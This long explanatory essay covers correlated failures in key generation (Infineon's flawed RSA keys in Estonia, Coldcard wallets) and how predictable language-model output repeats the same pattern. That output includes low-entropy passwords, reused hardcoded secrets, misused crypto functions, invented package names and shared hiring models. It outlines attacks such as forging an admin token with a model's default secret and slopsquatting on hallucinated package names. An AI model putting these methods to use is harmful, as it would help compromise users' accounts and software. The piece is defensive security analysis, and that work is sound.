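Infineon had known about the flaw since 1 February 2017, seven months before Estonia found out. Former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves claimed that Gemalto, which made the identity cards, had learned of the flaw in February and told its commercial customers but not its public-sector ones, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates of 760,000 ID* (2017).

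The police's legal claim was narrower and didn't depend on Ilves's accusation. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* explains that the contract required Gemalto to pass on important information immediately. The police say Gemalto told them nothing until 5 September, when it confirmed the flaw in reply to a question they had sent the day before. Gemalto's representatives disputed this. In a statement about the wider dispute, Gemalto denied breaching its obligations and said it had been willing to settle out of court.

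A much larger claim, for €152 million, concerned a different flaw. Gemalto had generated the private keys of more than 74,000 cards outside the chip, which the contract prohibited. The two sides settled the claim in 2021 for €2.2 million, less than 2% of the amount sought. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* appears to confuse the two flaws.

*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Paršovs, 2020) describes finding that flaw by analysing certificates collected from the public certificate directory. Some cards belonging to different people had the same private key, so those people could impersonate each other. A separate manufacturing error had corrupted some of the public keys, and in one case Paršovs could recover the whole private key. Closing the directory in 2017 made attacks harder, but a permanent closure would also have prevented research like this.

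RIA blamed the official warning channels as well as the supplier. It found that the channels were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, so they didn't work well for a flaw nobody was known to have exploited. Estonia acted because the researchers contacted it directly.

### Slovakia and Spain

RIA names ten other countries whose identity documents had chips with the flaw, including Slovakia and Spain. It puts the worldwide total at a billion or more chips but gives no calculation. The researchers' estimate was far lower, at least tens of millions of devices. RIA also had a reason to present Estonia's cards as a small part of a global problem.

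According to RIA, other countries revoked their affected certificates because they lacked Estonia's option of suspending them. In November 2017, Spain revoked the certificates on cards issued since April 2015, and holders had to go to a police station to get new ones. Slovakia also revoked its certificates, but it kept RSA and issued new ones with 3,072-bit keys, which the published attack cannot break.

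Revoking the certificates was safer because it permanently ended the risk from each one. It was also easier in countries where people seldom used their identity cards online. In Estonia, nearly 5,000 services relied on the card, and paper was no longer a practical alternative for most of them.

### What to publish and when

The researchers warned Infineon almost nine months before they published their full method, while Estonia had two months' warning. They released the fingerprint test two weeks before the method. CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, said this delay was meant to give people time to change their keys.

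Most owners have no other way to check their keys, but a test like this can also help attackers. Someone who already knows how to factor Infineon's keys learns nothing new from the test, because the attack relies on the same pattern. But the test can help others discover the attack, as it helped Bernstein and Lange.

The researchers could have offered the test only through a website and kept its code secret. Owners could have safely submitted their public keys, which aren't secret. But certificate authorities and large companies need to run the test themselves on thousands of keys. A patient attacker might also have worked out the pattern by making small changes to a weak key and checking whether the website still flagged it.

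Publicity increased the danger in Estonia, at least in the short run. In Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017), Ratas linked the suspension to the attention the flaw received once people knew how many products it affected. By then, Bernstein and Lange had suggested that fast graphics cards might reduce the average energy cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key to $2,000.

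Private warnings, the alternative to publicity, often go no further than the first company to receive them. Researchers warned manufacturers about weak router keys in 2012, but most of them published no advisory. Estonia heard nothing from its supplier until it asked. Seznam fixed its email key only after Böck publicly listed it as unfixed.

Warning the largest owners directly and much earlier would probably have been better. If Estonia had heard in February, it could have had the new card software ready before the public knew about the flaw. But every additional person who knows a secret might leak it, and a government with 750,000 cards to update has to involve many people.

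Even a short delay is possible only when honest researchers find the flaw first. Coldcard owners learned of the flaw in their devices after the thefts had begun, and they had to move their bitcoin to new wallets before it was stolen.

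## Combining independent generators to avoid a single point of failure

Some Coldcard owners didn't have to move their bitcoin because they had rolled dice when they set up the device and added the results to its own random numbers. Coinkite does not consider a recovery phrase at risk from the flaw if at least 50 fair, private rolls went into it. These owners' devices generated random numbers as weak as everyone else's, but a thief would also have had to guess the dice rolls.

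### Why mixing works

A common way to combine two random numbers is XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 XOR 0110 is 1101. Suppose an attacker knows that a broken generator produced 0110 but knows nothing about the other number. Each of the 16 possible values of that number gives a different result, so all 16 results are still equally likely.

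The same reasoning works when neither source is perfect. Let A and B be independent, and let m be the probability of A's most likely value. For any value of B, only one value of A gives a particular result, and A takes that value with probability at most m, so no result has a probability above m. Swapping A and B shows that no result is more likely than B's most likely value either, so the mixture has at least as much min-entropy as the better source.

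This guarantee depends on the sources being independent. A number XORed with itself is always zero, and someone who sees one input before choosing the other can make the result any value they want. The two sources together must also have enough entropy. Mixing can at best add their entropy, so 40 bits and 20 bits make no more than 60. Coldcard's software XORed the outputs of two generators, but both were copies of Yasmarang, and one started from constants in the public code. Block points out that an attacker who can reproduce both inputs can also reproduce their XOR.

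The mixing must also happen where the flaw can't undo it. Debian users who supplied their own random file got no extra protection, because the faulty code discarded that data too. Extra randomness wouldn't have protected Infineon's keys either, because the formula produced keys with the same pattern whatever random numbers were used.

A fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of entropy per roll, so 50 rolls give 129 bits, just over the 128 that Coldcard's design called for. Ten rolls would add only 26 bits. If the die were biased so that its most likely face came up a quarter of the time, 50 rolls would still have 100 bits of min-entropy.

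Coinkite also treats a strong, unique passphrase as protection against immediate theft, because the wallet's keys then depend on a secret that the device didn't generate. It still tells owners who use one to replace their seed phrase. People often choose guessable passphrases, and anyone who forgets theirs loses the money.

### A backup that kept only 32 bits

The newer Coldcards used their secure elements as "a backup to a backup", but the firmware kept only four bytes of the 32-byte hash of their output.

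The generator that received those four bytes could not have held the full 256-bit hash, because it stores only three 32-bit numbers and one 8-bit number, 104 bits in all. The firmware could instead have mixed the full hash directly into each new recovery phrase. The phrases would then have been safe despite the mistake in the main generator, as long as the secure elements' numbers were sound.

Even so, the 32 bits may have multiplied a thief's work by up to 4.3 billion, which could turn a one-second search into one that takes over a century. But 32 bits is little to get from 40 bytes of input.

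Owners can also combine whole devices in a multisignature wallet, which requires signatures from several keys, such as any two of three, before it releases money. Block warns that this doesn't help if every key comes from an affected Coldcard. A thief has to work out two keys to empty a two-of-three wallet, so the owner needs at least two keys from sound generators.

Suppose two wallets each have an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. An owner who splits savings between them has about a 2% chance of losing half. If spending instead requires keys from both wallets, the chance of a thief getting the money through these flaws falls to 0.01%, although losing either key would lock the owner out.

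### Making an RSA key together

Combining two RSA keys is harder, because the XOR of two primes is usually not prime. Nemec and colleagues propose having independent implementations generate each key together, which therefore requires a multi-party protocol. Each participant holds a share of the secret, and the key stays safe as long as no more than a set number of participants are faulty or malicious.

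In 2014, three years before the Infineon flaw became public, Arnis Paršovs proposed a method in which a card's manufacturer and its owner each contribute a 2,048-bit part to a 4,096-bit key with four primes. With small numbers, the manufacturer might contribute 55 = 5 × 11 and the owner 91 = 7 × 13, for a combined modulus of 5,005. Someone who can factor 55 but not 91 still can't compute the private exponent. If Infineon's library had generated one part and a sound program the other, the combined key would have been about as strong as an ordinary 2,048-bit key.

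The split would also limit what a dishonest or careless manufacturer could do. It would have protected the Estonians whose keys Gemalto generated outside the chip, because a manufacturer with only half of each key couldn't have made a usable copy.

The drawback is that the card and its owner must run an interactive protocol before first use. Other methods have costs of their own:

- One requires the parties to cooperate every time they sign something.
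- A faster one uses three primes, but smartcards usually offer only the standard two-prime operations.
- Protocols that protect against a participant who actively cheats are slow even on ordinary computers and take far too long on a card.

Nemec and colleagues acknowledge that all of these need changes to existing software and protocols, which makes them less suitable for older systems.

Elliptic-curve keys, which Estonia switched to, are much easier to combine. Two parties can each pick a number in the allowed range and add them, wrapping around to zero if the total exceeds the range. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, so is the sum. Nemec and colleagues cite an implementation of shared key generation for these systems that is efficient enough for smartcards.

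### When two sources fail together

All these schemes assume that the sources don't share a flaw. Safety engineers can estimate the effect of a shared flaw with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes how the model divides a component's failures into those that happen separately and those with a cause that affects every component. β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause.

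If each of two sources has a probability p of being badly flawed, the probability that both are flawed is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.0001, so a 10% overlap makes a joint failure almost 11 times as likely.

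| Shared fraction β | Both of two sources fail | All of three sources fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 0.00500 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With β at 0.1, a second source makes failure about nine times less likely, but a third adds very little. Finding and removing whatever the first two have in common would help more. The model exaggerates the problem somewhat because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every source, but two of three generators might use a library that the third doesn't.

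IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β, which gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and that the standard doesn't explain them. These figures are for industrial equipment, so they don't establish β for key generators.

The known key flaws suggest that the chance of two generators failing together can be high even when different people write the code. Two good libraries on one of the routers with shared primes would probably have failed together, because both would have read random bytes from Linux before it had gathered enough entropy. Similarly, Libbitcoin Explorer, Trust Wallet's extension and the LuBian wallets all relied on the Mersenne Twister.

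The Infineon flaw was more isolated. Nemec and colleagues found no sign of the same pattern in cards from five other manufacturers, so adding a second chip from one of those companies would probably have helped. But their test could have missed a slightly different version of Infineon's formula.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run every version and accept the majority answer. The predicted reliability of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently.

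In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

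Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two occasions eight failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together about 127 times.

Two of the programs, version 8 from the University of Virginia and version 20 from the University of California, Irvine, failed 323 and 936 times respectively in a million tests. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that made version 8 fail. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

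Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

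Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students, the development process was casual, the program was small and the testing was inadequate. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that Knight and Leveson's programs were more reliable than their critics' wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that the critics had also used students. The critics had counted identical mistakes in the code but hadn't tested statistically whether the programs failed together, which can happen even when the mistakes are different. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a group that included one of the critics, also found that failures weren't independent.

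Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. The objection about students has some merit, since The Shape of Code notes that later studies found much lower error rates, but a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

The experiment doesn't give a value of β for other software, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested. Measurement may be impossible for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

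Combining versions can reduce failures even when the versions tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking a majority vote in every possible group of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

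Most of that gain came from outvoting unusual mistakes. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting couldn't fix an error that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. The most common error was drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Mixing random sources tolerates more failures than voting does, because one good source is enough and the system doesn't have to identify it.

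### One good library or many

Having people use different software does not by itself reduce the expected damage from flaws. Suppose every library has a 1% chance of a catastrophic flaw. If everyone uses the same library, there is a 1% chance that every key is weak. If people are spread evenly across 100 libraries with independent flaws, 1% of keys will be weak on average, so the expected damage is the same. Spreading people out almost rules out a total collapse, but it makes it likely (63%) that at least one library is flawed. If the extra libraries are home-made and have a 5% chance of a flaw, the expected damage is about five times as high.

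Several of the flaws that weakened keys support the case for sharing components. Coldcard's move to Bitcoin's well-reviewed library for elliptic-curve calculations was sound, as Coinkite says, and the company made its mistake when integrating the library. Debian's flaw came from a local change to OpenSSL, so people who used the original version were safe. Shared software also makes weak keys easier to find once someone understands the flaw. One fingerprint test covers every key from Infineon's faulty method, whereas a hundred home-made generators might each need their own test.

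Infineon's library is the best evidence on the other side. Nemec and colleagues explain that developers had good reasons to choose it, including its protections against attackers who measure or disturb the chip. Although it was written by experts and certified, it still produced weak keys in many products. CryptoJS likewise passed one bad function to at least five wallet apps.

One fix to a shared component does not always protect everyone who uses it. Coinkite released corrected firmware for every affected model, and Debian repaired its package for all its users, but the old keys stayed weak. Infineon's library was often in read-only memory, so it could not be updated.

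On balance, most developers should use a well-reviewed shared library and add an independent source of randomness, rather than write their own generator. This keeps the benefits of expert code, protects against a failure like Coldcard's, and adds almost no computing time. Protecting against a failure like Infineon's requires a second implementation to help make the key itself, which takes little computation for elliptic-curve keys but is still awkward for RSA.

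## Passwords and code that many people obtain from the same language model

Some people now get passwords from a language model instead of a random number generator. Others ask a model to write programs, which may contain a hard-coded secret or use cryptographic functions incorrectly. Patterns in one model's output can therefore end up in many unrelated accounts and products.

### How a model picks a password

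A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in a password, often single characters. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, using patterns it learned from its training text. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Passwords from a language model can be weak even when the random draw is sound, because the model gives the possible characters very unequal probabilities. A proper password generator that uses 70 characters gives each a probability of 1/70, so every character adds 6.13 bits of entropy. If a model gives the digit 2 a probability of 99.7%, that character adds only about 0.03 bits.

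Some models let users change the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature helps, but it can leave a character easy to predict. If one character has a probability of 99.7% and the only alternative has 0.3%, the first still has a probability of about 95% at a temperature of 2.

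### Fifty requests for a password

In February 2026 the security firm Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, the best-known test of passwords generated by language models. Researchers sent the request "Please generate a password" 50 times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, starting a new conversation every time.

Only 30 of Claude's 50 passwords were different, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Password-strength calculators rated a similar Claude password at about 100 bits. None of the 50 passwords repeated a character, although only about 16% of random 16-character passwords would avoid a repeat. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with v, and 41 of Gemini's began with K or k.

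Irregular estimated the entropy of the passwords in two ways. For Claude, the researchers counted how often each character appeared in each position and applied Shannon's formula, which gave 27 bits instead of the 98 expected from a random password. For GPT-5.2, they used token probabilities from the model, because OpenAI's programming interface returns those of the five most likely tokens at each step. One 20-character password had about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random one.

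At a million guesses a second, searching 27 bits takes just over two minutes and searching 20 bits takes one second. Twenty bits is about a million possibilities, less than four times the number of Debian's weak keys of a given size.

Even these estimates probably overstate the passwords' strength. The 27-bit figure treats the positions as independent, but the characters tend to come in fixed sequences. The most common password also has a probability of 36%, which an average doesn't show. The set's min-entropy is therefore only 1.5 bits, and an attacker who tried that one password would have been right 18 times out of 50. One of GPT-5.2's passwords also appears twice in the published list. If the model were choosing evenly among a million passwords, the chance of any repeat in 50 requests would be about 1 in 850.

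The test used only one short request, and someone who asks for a different length or mentions what the password is for may get something else. It also used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that the ordinary Claude app adds. The search times assume that the attacker has stolen a file of password hashes made with a fast hash function. A website that locks an account after a few wrong attempts would stop a search of a million passwords, but not an attacker whose first guess is correct.

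Changing the temperature made little difference. The main test used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, two of ten requests still produced the most common password, and at 0 all ten did.

The security company GitGuardian repeated the test on 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but that is weak evidence of security, because a generator with only 20 bits of entropy would repeat a password in about 2% of such tests. Shared fragments revealed more than repeated passwords did. The sequence `Gx#8dL` appeared in 96% of the passwords from one version of Llama, and `#kL9` appeared in passwords from the models of four different companies.

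### Tests of random numbers, including on newer models

Academic studies have mostly tested how well language models produce random numbers and strings, and have consistently found that they do it poorly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that 11 models performed poorly when drawing numbers from 15 standard probability distributions.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the test closest to Irregular's, in which each model was asked for 1,000 random strings of 16 characters. Every model used some characters significantly more often than others. The test counted single characters, not repeats of whole strings, so it doesn't show how many guesses an attacker would need.

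On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin asked six newer models for six different numbers between 1 and 49, using four wordings and 200 requests per model (*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, 2026). There are almost 14 million possible combinations, so the chance of any repeat in 200 random draws is about 1 in 700.

| Model | Valid answers | Different combinations | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
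| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 200 | 30 | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |

The wording of the request greatly affected how often Grok repeated the same combination. The top combination's share of answers was 8% for one request for random numbers and 72% for another that mentioned the lottery.

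Żatuchin didn't rule out caching, in which a company stores an answer and sends it again when it receives the same request. Caching could explain some of the repeats within one model, but it is a poor explanation for why Gemini and Grok, which belong to different companies, both gave the combination 7, 14, 23, 31, 42 and 48 most often.

### When the model calls a real generator

A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, can avoid the problem by running a command such as `openssl rand`, which returns bytes from OpenSSL's random number generator. The model's token probabilities don't affect those bytes, so a password made from them is as unpredictable as the generator's output.

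Agents sometimes run a proper generator and sometimes write the password themselves. In Irregular's trials, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini CLI usually ran a generator when the user asked them to "generate" a password, but wrote it themselves when asked to "suggest" one. OpenAI's Codex used a generator only some of the time, even at its highest reasoning setting. Irregular gave examples but didn't count how often each happened, so the trials don't establish a rate.

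An agent asked to set up a database may choose a password and write it into a configuration file without the user knowing. Some agents often used a properly generated password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could use one produced by the model when the request left out that word.

The generator also has to be suitable and properly seeded. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers with tools, but it warns about code that sets a fixed seed, which programmers often do to make experiments repeatable. If a model writes such code, it also has to pick the seed, so it makes a predictable choice of seed instead of a predictable choice of password. Python's ordinary `random` module would be a bad choice for passwords even with a good seed, because it uses the Mersenne Twister, the generator behind the Milk Sad thefts.

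### How many of these passwords are in use

Irregular searched GitHub for short fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions.

GitGuardian ran a much larger search, covering 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It used its 8,000 sample passwords to build Markov chains, simple models that give the probability of each character based on the one before it. With these, it classified about 28,000 of the passwords (0.08%) as generated by language models, and concluded that the problem is "not widespread".

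The true number could be higher or lower. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 1,200, errors alone would account for all 28,000. But GitGuardian left out xAI's models because their passwords looked too much like weak human ones, and passwords on GitHub are a poor guide to those that people keep private. Some matches are convincing, including 41 in which the record of the code change named Claude as a co-author.

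An attacker could use the same Markov chains to guess passwords. Password-cracking programs already have a mode that tries likely sequences first, and GitGuardian showed one such program producing guesses that resembled Claude's passwords.

### Secrets that come with the program

Generated programs can also contain identical secrets. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti had various models write 20,656 web applications. The text `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Several models used it, and each model also repeated its own set of secrets across unrelated applications.

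Many web applications give each user who logs in a token that records who they are and what they may do. The server signs the token with a secret so that users can't alter it. In one restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5, the signing secret was `supersecretjwt`, the secret GPT-5 used most often. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed the token to read "admin", signed it with that secret and got into the administrator's pages.

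These were test applications, and a careful developer would replace the secret before putting one online. But the researcher had asked for applications ready for real use, and the code runs with the original secret, so it is easy to forget to replace it. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that models tend to fill in a secret where human answers on the programming site Stack Overflow leave the reader to supply one. Invicti blames the examples in the models' training data. The company sells a scanner that now looks for these secrets, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it published the applications so that others can check the count.

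### Misused cryptographic functions

Other faults are the same kind of mistake repeated, although the code itself may vary. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models for Java programs that performed 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data or checking a website's certificate. They worded each task in three ways and collected 30 programs for each wording. When the request didn't mention security, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs misused a security function, as did 58.5% of the 973 from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. The mistakes included predictable keys, fixed passwords and outdated hash functions.

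The faults were concentrated in certain tasks. In six of the 12 tasks, every valid Llama program had a fault, while in two others none did. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in three tasks, including generating random numbers, but often made them when storing keys and deriving them from passwords. A developer who asked the same model again, or compared its code with a colleague's, would therefore often have found the same kind of mistake.

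How much a repeated fault helps an attacker depends on the kind of fault. Programs that fail to check a server's certificate are all open to the same attack, with no secret to guess. If each program contains a different fixed password, the attacker has to find each one separately. Lu and colleagues counted kinds of misuse, so their results don't show how often the exact values matched.

A general instruction to write secure code cut GPT-5.5's rate by about half, to roughly 18%, but lowered Llama's by only five percentage points. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of relevant mistakes, they found none in 1,016 valid programs, but the descriptions covered the same mistakes they were checking for. They also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and didn't let it test or revise its code, so an agent that tests and revises its code may do better.

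Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, tested whether an outsider could predict a program's faults from its visible features. They used 1,050 programs from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, they made a table linking features such as logins and file uploads to the faults that scanning software usually found with them. Claude's table, for instance, linked password logins to insecure random numbers. In up to 86% of programs, the predictions included at least one fault that the scanners reported, even when the table had been built without that type of application.

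This is good evidence that the faults follow a pattern, but one correct prediction is a weak test when the table lists about 13 for each program. A scanner's warning also doesn't prove that a flaw is usable. When Invicti's researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious warnings about generated applications, only a handful were real.

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) reported vulnerabilities in 57% of the 56 encryption programs that compiled, meaning that a computer could turn them into working software. Nearly all of these were minor faults in error handling, which might let an attacker crash the program. Only two programs had critical faults: one contained a fixed key, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a value that need not be secret but must be different for each message in this kind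 of encryption. Another 184 programs didn't compile, most often because they called functions that don't exist, but a developer would notice that immediately.

### Packages that don't exist

Models also invent names of packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Normally the download fails and the programmer discovers that the package doesn't exist. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models invent, upload malicious code under one of them and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

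*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from four companies on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. An earlier study used the same questions on 2024 models and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the worst rates have fallen sharply but the best have barely changed.

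How often models invent software packages depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that people run on their own computers and found invented packages in 0–10% of answers to routine requests and in 40–73% of answers to requests designed to provoke them.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These were only 5% of the 2,282 different names invented in the study, but they made up 42% of all mentions of invented names. On average, two models shared about 22% of the different names they had invented between them. An attacker who registered one of the 104 names could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries reserve or block some of them. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so many may be ordinary confusions that human programmers share.

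Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. One of the new packages contained malware, which the registry removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models suggested at least 23 other names that had previously belonged to malicious packages.

None of these studies reports a theft or breach traced to a password generated by a model, a secret in generated code or a package that a model invented. Churilov doesn't report that anyone installed the new malicious package because a model had recommended it. A theft or breach involving a model's password could be hard to recognise, since an attacker who guesses the password logs in just as its owner would, and the victim may not remember where it came from.

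## How far a shared model's errors resemble a shared key flaw

A predictable password from a language model is a weak secret like any other, and an attacker can guess it the way thieves guessed recovery phrases. But people mostly ask models for other things, such as answers, code and opinions on job applicants. Mistakes in these can also reach many people at once, although they resemble a key flaw in some respects more than in others:

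| Property | Cryptographic keys | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| One source, many users | One library can generate most of the keys of a given kind | Millions of people use the same few models, and models from different companies make many of the same mistakes |
| Output looks normal | A weak key encrypts and signs like a strong one | Often true, but someone who knows the subject can spot many errors |
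| Defect visible only across many outputs | Usually true until someone knows what pattern to look for | True of predictable passwords and biased decisions, but not of most factual mistakes |
| Reusable attack work | One list or method works on every affected key | True of fixed secrets and invented package names, partly true of flaws in code |
| Updates leave past output unrepaired | Old keys stay weak | True of saved code, passwords and decisions, but someone who asks again gets the new model's answer |

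### The argument that sharing does harm

Computer-security researchers have long compared shared software to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm without any such disaster, even if it is more accurate than what each user had before.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

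In a simplified version, there is one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. A manager spots the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. A manager or algorithm that misses this candidate ranks them last.

- If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 80% of the time. Otherwise both pass them over.
- If each firm uses its own manager, both managers miss the candidate only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so one of the firms hires them 84% of the time.

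Yet each firm has a reason to use the algorithm. This table gives one firm's chance of getting the outstanding candidate:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own manager |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| Firm uses its own manager | 36% | 42% |

The 36%, for example, is the average of 60% when the firm chooses first and 12% when it chooses second, which is the 20% chance that the algorithm missed the candidate times 60%. The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and end up with 40% each instead of 42%. Two independent managers protect against a missed candidate much as two independent random sources protect a key, because one can fail as long as the other doesn't.

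The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough. At 90% accuracy, sharing it would work better than relying on the two managers. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. In one case with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another the total fell by about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concluded that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modelled.

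### People whom every system rejects

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at applicants instead of firms. They divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants should be rejected by all three. If 25% actually are, the ratio is 2.

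Researchers then tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people more often. Models trained on exactly the same data generally did so more than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so checking each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model (a general-purpose model adapted to particular tasks) gave mixed results. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation. A shared component therefore doesn't always produce shared failures. Infineon's formula, by contrast, put its pattern in every key that the fast method generated.

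Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real decisions. The study covered 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to decide whether to recommend them. These were older machine-learning models, not language models.

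The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions for all four, and 4% of people who applied to ten for all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, roughly 3% and 0.02% would have been rejected for every position. The study's own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed rates.

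The researchers contrasted this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where the rejections looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the experimenters made their applicants equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and some may be poor candidates for many jobs. But the vendor also reused game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times.

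The researchers had the vendor run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and 52 of the models recommended even the least successful applicant. An applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is exaggerated. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of algorithms doesn't change how many people go without one. Even when firms share an algorithm, a runner-up at the first firm can be the top remaining candidate at the second. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and remove. They accept that several different algorithms can use more information than one, although a single system combining them all might do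 as well.

Sharing a hiring model need not leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs is fixed, because when one applicant loses a job, another gets it. But nobody gains in the same way when a million people receive the same wrong answer or the same weak key.

### How often different models make the same mistake

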